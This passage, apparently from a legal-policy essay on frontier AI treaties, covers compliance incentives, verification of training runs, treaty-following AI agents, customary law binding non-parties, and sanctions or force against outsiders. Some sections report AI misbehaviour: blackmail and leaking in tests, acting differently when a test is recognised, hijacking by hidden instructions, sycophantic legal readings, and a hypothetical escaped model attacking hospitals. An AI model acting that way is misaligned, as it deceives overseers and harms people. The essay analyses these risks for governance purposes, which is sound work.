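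Penalties can partly offset a large prize. If sanctions or the loss of chip deliveries reduced the cheat's payoff after detection from 1 to −10, the required *d* with *T* = 50 and *k* = 1 would fall from 0.959 to 0.78. This helps only if the other parties would impose them. The model also assumes that the injured state stops cooperating after a breach, although A, for example, might do better by keeping its own cap.

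A fixed end date also weakens the incentive to comply with a treaty. In the final round, the states have no future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. If both expect this, they also have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real governments are seldom so calculating, and under Finke's proposal for a five-year AI treaty they could also agree to an extension. But a treaty that both sides expected to lapse would depend heavily on something other than reciprocity.

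For frontier AI, nobody knows what *T* is. A forbidden model might bring a modest commercial lead or a decisive military one. If the lead lasted so long that the cheating state did better than *R* even after the treaty collapsed, *P* would be higher than *R* for that state, and no value of *d* would make it comply. If the model were likely to escape its developers' control, *T* might be lower than *R*, and a government that understood this would avoid training it even without a treaty. A government's beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as any clause in the treaty. Evidence that convinced both the US and Chinese governments that the largest models were unsafe would make a treaty easier to keep.

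### Finding a forbidden run

Inspections mainly work by reducing *k*. Research on verifying limits on computing usually starts with hardware because, as Miotti notes, there are few chip makers and large data centres are visible from space. Governments could register each chip at the factory, track its sale and have inspectors count chips in data centres. Electricity records can also help find undeclared data centres.

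Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. About 1,300 H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in three months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The chips would draw roughly two megawatts, which a government could easily hide within the normal power use of a large data centre that runs chatbots.

Researchers are therefore also looking for ways to check the computation itself. A developer could keep a detailed log of a training run and save copies of the model along the way. An inspector would choose a few stretches at random and repeat them on other chips to see whether the results matched. Devices on the chips, or on the cables between them, could also record activity. Training one large model usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions can be split into smaller, more separate jobs.

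Most of these methods still need much more development, and they have to work in a building owned by the government, whose engineers could spend months trying to tamper with a recording device. A log of declared runs doesn't cover chips that the government never declared. A developer might also split a run across several sites or disguise it as ordinary use, though this would probably slow the run down.

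Secrecy is a political obstacle as well as a technical one. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on building treaty compliance into AI systems, notes that intrusive monitoring can reveal sensitive information and that this has undercut past arms control agreements. An American inspector with enough access to rule out a forbidden run may also learn how a Chinese military model works. The two governments could run the checks on computers that both trust and that output only a yes or a no, but they would first have to agree on who builds them.

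Timing matters more for AI treaties than it did for missile treaties. An inspector who finds a missile can still demand its destruction, but a finished model fits on storage devices that a person can carry, and its owner can copy it before anyone complains. Checks before and during a training run, including advance notice of large runs, are therefore more useful than even an excellent investigation afterwards.

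### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes *treaty-following* AI agents, which would generally carry out their users' instructions but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. The article focuses on agents that governments use, for example in military planning or intelligence work.

Before accepting a task, such an agent could look for treaty provisions that the task might violate. It would consider the plausible interpretations and, if the text is unclear, consult other applicable law or the rulings of a body that the treaty has set up. It would then estimate how likely the task is to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk exceeds a level that the treaty itself could define. If an officer in B's army asked the agent to organise a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty capped runs at 10²⁵, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a smaller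 run.

Ordinary AI agents could make treaties harder to keep. Human officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order, leak it to the press, or worry about being prosecuted after a change of government. An agent loyal only to its user might do none of this. It could also break a treaty without an order because the breach would serve its government, and other states could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. The article cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

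It is unclear whether AI agents can interpret treaties well enough. In 2025, researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary case before the ICJ. The arguments received average to superior scores, with a few nearly perfect. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. An agent might also give a sensible legal argument that did not actually lead to its decision, a problem Deeks and Hollis noticed when they questioned ChatGPT about customary international law.

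An agent may also favour the reading that its user wants. Developers train many models on human ratings, which can encourage the models to agree with people instead of being accurate. In a dispute over whether China could veto an emergency cut in the cap, Chinese agents might conclude that it could, while American agents might conclude the opposite. Each country could then sincerely claim that its agents were following the treaty. A body that could issue binding interpretations would help, provided both countries' agents had to use them.

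The unreliability of AI agents is at least as serious a difficulty. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, leading models have resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information in tests, often despite direct instructions not to. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Outsiders can also hijack an agent with instructions hidden in a web page or document. A developer that cannot reliably make its agents follow its own instructions, as OpenAI could not in the Medicare breach, would struggle to make them follow a treaty.

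Even a reliable agent would not reassure A unless A knew that B was using it. B could publish the agent's instructions and still run a different version. Checking which version B runs could be harder than counting chips, because software is easy to copy, change and hide. B could also give the forbidden task to human engineers or, as the article mentions, to another department's agents. The article leaves aside agents that private companies deploy, so its proposal would have to be extended to cover the developers that build most frontier models.

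So the proposal cannot yet replace inspections, but it could help a government that wants to comply. Such a government could adopt treaty-following agents on its own, without proving anything to a rival, to reduce the risk of its software violating a treaty that its ministers meant to keep. Chayes and Chayes would regard such a violation as a failure of control, which a government can correct with better tools. A government that had decided to cheat would use other agents, so its treaty partners would still have to find the chips.

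## States that stay out, and treaties that turn into custom

Inspectors may look for undeclared chips in a country that has joined an AI treaty, because its government agreed to let them in. A country that stays out has agreed to nothing and can train what it likes unless custom forbids it, so the treaty could fail even if every party kept it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

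### What a treaty does to outsiders

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party (a *third state*) without its consent. The commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* calls this the negative side of *pacta sunt servanda*, since agreements bind only those who made them. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles declared that the customs-free zones on French territory around Geneva no longer suited present conditions, and France took this as ending them. Switzerland, which benefited from the zones, was not a party. In 1932 the ICJ's predecessor held that this provision of the treaty bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

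An outsider can accept a duty without joining the treaty, but under Article 35 it must do so expressly and in writing. Rights are easier to give, because Article 36 presumes that an outsider agrees to a right unless it indicates otherwise. An outsider that uses the right must respect any conditions attached. Suppose a treaty obliges its parties to warn every state within a day if a model escapes. A country that never joined could claim the warning, and would have to keep it confidential if the treaty required this of recipients. Under Article 37, once an outsider has accepted a duty, the parties normally need its agreement to change that duty. They also need its consent to take back a right if they meant the right to be irrevocable without that consent.

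Article 38 leaves room for an exception. A treaty rule can become custom and so bind a state outside the treaty without that state's specific consent.

### Germany and the North Sea

In the 1960s West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had to divide the seabed of the North Sea. Article 6 of a 1958 convention required neighbours that could not agree on a boundary to use an *equidistance line*, which is equally far from both coasts at every point, unless special circumstances justified another one. Germany's coast curves inwards between the other two, so equidistance lines would have met offshore and left Germany with a small wedge of seabed. According to Sovereign Limits' *The North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, Denmark and the Netherlands were parties to the convention but Germany was not. Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it.

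Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had accepted the equidistance rule anyway through its statements and conduct. The ICJ replied that, at most, Germany had not specifically opposed the rule at first, which was not enough to infer acceptance. By the same reasoning, a government does not become bound by an AI treaty by praising it at a summit.

That left custom. A treaty rule can also be a customary rule in three ways:

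- *Codification*: the treaty writes down a customary rule that already exists.
- *Crystallisation*: a rule that was still emerging becomes firm as states negotiate and adopt the treaty.
- *Generation*: the treaty comes first, and states later follow its rule because they believe the law requires this of everyone.

Denmark and the Netherlands conceded that Article 6 had not codified established custom. They argued instead that equidistance followed from the idea of a continental shelf, because each part of the seabed belongs to the nearest coast. The Court disagreed, because a country has rights over its shelf as the continuation of its land under the sea, and an equidistance line can give one country seabed that continues another's land.

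The Court assessed crystallisation by looking at how the International Law Commission had come to propose the rule. In 1953 the Commission put four methods to a committee of hydrographers, who chose equidistance, apparently for practical convenience, and warned that it would not always be equitable. The Commission still had doubts three years later. The convention also let states make reservations to Article 6, but not to its first three articles. Since no state can opt out of custom through a reservation, the drafters presumably did not regard Article 6 as custom.

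The Court accepted that a treaty rule can become custom, but it set demanding conditions. The rule must be suitable as a general rule of law, but Article 6 put agreement between neighbours first and left "special circumstances" vague. Participation in the treaty must be wide and include the states whose interests are specially affected, and the convention had too few ratifications. The convention had also been in force for less than five years. A custom can form that quickly, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform. Denmark and the Netherlands could cite only about fifteen boundaries. More than half the states concerned were or soon became parties, so they were presumably applying the convention, and nothing showed that the others had felt legally obliged to use equidistance.

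Germany won the *North Sea Continental Shelf cases* (1969) by eleven votes to six. The three countries had to negotiate their boundaries according to equitable principles, and the boundaries they agreed on in 1971 gave Germany considerably more seabed than equidistance would have.

Another treaty on the sea did become custom. *Customary International Law through Treaty Consensus* (Enabulele, 2024) notes that the ICJ "had no difficulty" applying articles of the 1982 law of the sea convention to Colombia, which is not a party. Several of these articles concern the economic zone that a coastal state may claim up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Many states had claimed such zones before the convention entered into force in 1994. The United States, which has never joined, claimed one in 1983 while rejecting the convention's rules on mining the deep seabed.

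The zones spread quickly because the rule gave every coastal state something it wanted. A cap on AI training would limit the few states able to exceed it, so they would have much less reason to adopt it as a general rule.

### Baxter's paradox

In 1970, the American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out that the more states join a treaty, the harder it is to show that its rule is also custom. A party that follows the treaty may only be doing what it promised, so lawyers look for evidence of custom in the conduct of states outside it. If 60 of 190 states join, there are 130 outsiders to observe, but if 180 join, there are only ten.

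Nearly every state belongs to the UN, so few states outside the Charter remain whose practice could show that its ban on force is also custom. The ICJ still treated the ban as custom in *Nicaragua v. United States*. *Baxter's Paradox and the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force* (Pobjie 2024) examines two ways that custom could have emerged after 1945, either from practice and *opinio juris* or from the impact of the Charter itself.

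Thirlway (2017), in *Professor Baxter's Legacy*, doubts that this is a true paradox and knows of no dispute between states that has depended on it. He thinks lawyers often miscount the evidence for custom. In his view, they should exclude only practice between two parties to the treaty, because a party dealing with an outsider is not performing the treaty. They should also count a state that followed the rule before it joined. And if the parties cannot contribute evidence, lawyers should leave them out of the total number of states too. So if 85 per cent of the outsiders follow the rule as law, that may be enough to establish custom, even if there are only a few outsiders.

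James Crawford would instead presume *opinio juris* from very wide participation in a treaty. He cites the commission that decided claims from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. It treated the 1949 Geneva Conventions as custom, although Eritrea joined them only in 2000, after the war began. Thirlway points out that the two countries agreed the Conventions were custom, and that a state may stay out of a humanitarian treaty through inertia. Inertia is a less likely explanation when a government refuses a cap on its own AI companies.

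Carr and Scott, in *Multilateral Treaties and the Environment*, go further and find good reason to suppose that multilateral treaties create custom as soon as they come into force. They are responding to a real difficulty, since global problems need wide cooperation and treaties often have too few parties. But their view is hard to reconcile with the North Sea judgment, and it would largely defeat Article 34, because any large enough group of states could make law for the rest by signing a treaty among themselves.

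### A treaty without the United States

Suppose 150 states, including China, join a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations and requires outside tests of frontier models. The United States and 39 other states stay out.

The treaty could not codify a customary cap or a customary duty to test, since neither exists now. American opposition during the negotiations would make crystallisation unlikely. The treaty could generate new custom only later, and the cap is a poor candidate because a number that an expert body may change next month, and that inspectors can check only with the treaty's own machinery, does not look much like a general rule of law. The duty to test could more easily apply without the treaty.

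Under Thirlway's way of counting, 97.5 per cent of the forty outsiders comply if 39 of them never exceed the cap. But these 39 have no frontier developers and would stay below the cap without any rule. For a rule on sea boundaries, Thirlway would leave landlocked states out of the count because they cannot take part in the practice. If the count here likewise includes only states able to exceed the cap, the United States is the only outsider left, and compliance falls to zero.

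Baxter's paradox is therefore not the main obstacle. Even if lawyers counted all 150 parties as evidence of custom, they would still have to explain how a general rule on frontier AI had formed over the objections of the state most affected by it. If a rule did form, the United States could claim to be a persistent objector. The prospects for a customary rule would be much better if the United States and China both joined the treaty and only a Gulf state with large data centres stayed out.

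Custom would matter most if the United States joined the treaty and later left. Under Article 43, a state that withdraws is still bound by customary duties, including any that the treaty helped to create. For example, a state that left the Genocide Convention would still have to refrain from genocide. An American government that had accepted testing as a general legal duty for ten years could hardly claim to have been a persistent objector during that time.

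That duty would be hard to prove, because everything the United States did as a party might only have been compliance with the treaty. In a footnote, Thirlway imagines a custom that formed only among the few states outside a treaty. A state that then withdrew from the treaty would be bound by neither the treaty nor the custom, leaving it in a "uniquely lawless position". The parties can reduce this risk by stating publicly, while they are still members, that they regard testing as a duty under general international law. Crawford would let such statements count, while Thirlway is not sure that they are state practice in the traditional sense. They would still be much better evidence than silence.

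### Pressure on a state that stays out

A state breaches no legal duty by refusing to join a treaty, so the treaty's parties cannot take countermeasures in response. They can still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts.

The Montreal Protocol is the usual model. Its 1987 text required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states that had not joined, within a year of the protocol taking effect. The parties later agreed to ban exports to those states too, though they could exempt a state that met the same standards. Producers outside the protocol stood to lose most of their foreign customers, and eventually every UN member joined.

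Parties to a frontier AI treaty could stop selling chips and chip-making machines to states outside it and refuse to buy AI services from developers in those states. General customary law allows this, but a trade treaty may not. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted that the United States could in principle ban shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, but found that it had applied the ban unfairly. It upheld a revised version in 2001. An AI treaty would therefore be safer from a trade challenge if it exempted any outside state that accepted equivalent tests, as the Montreal Protocol did for chemicals. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* suggests that the right to life could also justify restrictions on AI if another state challenged them. A WTO panel, however, would look first to trade law's own exceptions, including those for health and security.

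The measures would work well against a country that buys all its chips abroad, but much less well against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. American developers depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so the parties would have some leverage, but using it could hurt them as much as it hurt the United States.

Selling chips with conditions may achieve more than banning sales. Suppose a Gulf state outside the treaty wants 100,000 chips. The supplying states could require it to register the chips, admit inspectors and stay below the cap. If the state agreed in writing and intended to be legally bound, it would owe those duties without joining the treaty, and the suppliers could use countermeasures if it breached them. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses,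 with sanctions if these incentives are not enough.

Governments have sold nuclear technology on such terms for decades. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has generally required buyers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, after the United States pressed it to do so. Chip suppliers might also make exceptions for a large customer or a close ally.

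The UN Security Council could impose a duty on every UN member, whether or not it had joined the treaty. In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors that try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution also bound India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is consistent with the rule on consent because UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Some governments still complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature.

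A resolution on frontier AI could not simply copy Resolution 1540, which defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", because a company might escape the rule by getting a government licence. The bigger problem is that the United States and China could veto any cap they opposed.

### Force against a state that stays out

A treaty gives its parties no right to attack a state that has not joined it. The UN Charter bans force between states, and *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) lists three exceptions: consent by the state where force is used, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence. A state that rejected the treaty has not consented to its enforcement clauses, and the parties cannot give themselves the Council's powers.

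Some drafters still try to cover states that stay out. *Article XII* of a draft treaty, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, "whether a Party or a non‑Party". These include cyber operations, seizing chips and destroying hardware, normally only after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. The parties would also promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention that promise could not bind a non-party that was attacked.

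The draft therefore relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. States have this right, whatever its limits, with or without an AI treaty. The treaty's parties could say that it shows how they interpret the Charter. But a later agreement on the Charter's meaning needs the support of the Charter's parties generally, and these include the state that stayed out of the AI treaty.

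Whether self-defence covers a training run depends mainly on when an attack counts as *imminent*, or about to happen. Terranova expects the word's meaning to adapt to new threats, including AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that powerful states would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. The final training run may also be the last chance for anyone to intervene.

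This is the best argument for a pre-emptive strike, but it would justify too many attacks. If fear of a rival's future superiority were enough, China could already claim a right to bomb American data centres, and the United States could claim the same right against China. A reasonable belief that a rival is becoming dangerously strong does not mean that an attack is about to happen.

Another page on the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, argues that governments that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, and that clear threats would deter most of the rest. It adds that if a state pressed ahead, saving the human race "ought to qualify" as a reason for limited military action. This is a serious moral argument, and hard to resist for anyone who shares its estimate of the danger. But it is a reason to break or change the law, and does not show that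 the law already permits the attack. The page also cites the 2025 American strike on Iran as a precedent, but one strike does not make later ones lawful.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, a deterrence regime they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. Some of this sabotage may fall below the level of force. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, on operations against Chinese data, finds it unlikely that secretly corrupting the data would count as a use of force, so the attacker would not need to prove self-defence. The corruption could still violate the target's sovereignty, at least on France's view of cyber operations, and it could not be a countermeasure unless the target had itself broken a legal duty.

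The legal position changes if an AI system is already attacking. Suppose a model escapes from a company in an outsider state and starts shutting down hospitals and power stations abroad, killing people. Most states would probably accept that harm on this scale can amount to an armed attack if a state or an armed group is responsible. Some also accept the disputed *unwilling or unable* doctrine, which lets a victim state use force against an armed group on another state's territory if that state will not or cannot stop the group.

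Terranova warns that applying the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to armed groups that use AI would expose poor countries to attack, because they are least able to stop such weapons. She would prefer to drop the word "unable". The problem may be even wider for an escaped frontier model, since the United States might not be able to stop it either. Keeping the word could make any country that lost control of a model a lawful target, but dropping it would bar a victim from striking a government that was trying its best and failing. It is also unclear whether a model that follows nobody's orders can carry out an "armed attack", because the doctrine developed around groups of people.

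### Whether gaps become permission

Supporters of an early treaty can argue that it would clarify custom even for states that stayed out, because it would give governments a text to accept or reject and produce practice that lawyers could count. The 200-mile zones show that a negotiation can do this before a treaty is in force. Sceptics can answer that an early treaty would have gaps, and that states would treat whatever it failed to forbid as permitted. A treaty that exempted military models, for example, might leave armies freer than they are under today's vague duty of care.

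Both arguments came up in the ICJ's 1996 nuclear weapons case. By then states had many treaties on making, testing and deploying nuclear weapons, but none that banned their use everywhere. Opponents of the weapons said these treaties were evidence that a complete ban was emerging. Nuclear powers and their allies said the treaties were based on the assumption that use could sometimes be lawful. The court accepted neither argument in full, concluding that the treaties might foreshadow a general ban but were not one themselves.

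The climate opinion shows that a treaty does not normally displace custom on the same subject. A military exemption would therefore free armies only from the treaty's own duties, so the sceptics' fear is exaggerated as a matter of law.

The fear is more justified when it comes to evidence. If the American and Chinese armies spent ten years openly training models under such an exemption, and nobody protested, that practice would make it harder for a customary limit on military models to develop. Other states' silence might even suggest that they accepted the practice as lawful. Without the treaty, the armies might have trained the same models, but they could not have cited a text in which 150 governments agreed to exempt them.

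An early treaty is still more likely to clarify custom than to weaken it, provided its drafters address its gaps openly. They could state in a clause that the treaty does not affect duties under general international law and that an exemption does not imply permission. If a government rejected this clause, the others would know that it wanted the exemption to count as permission, and could decide whether to sign on those terms.
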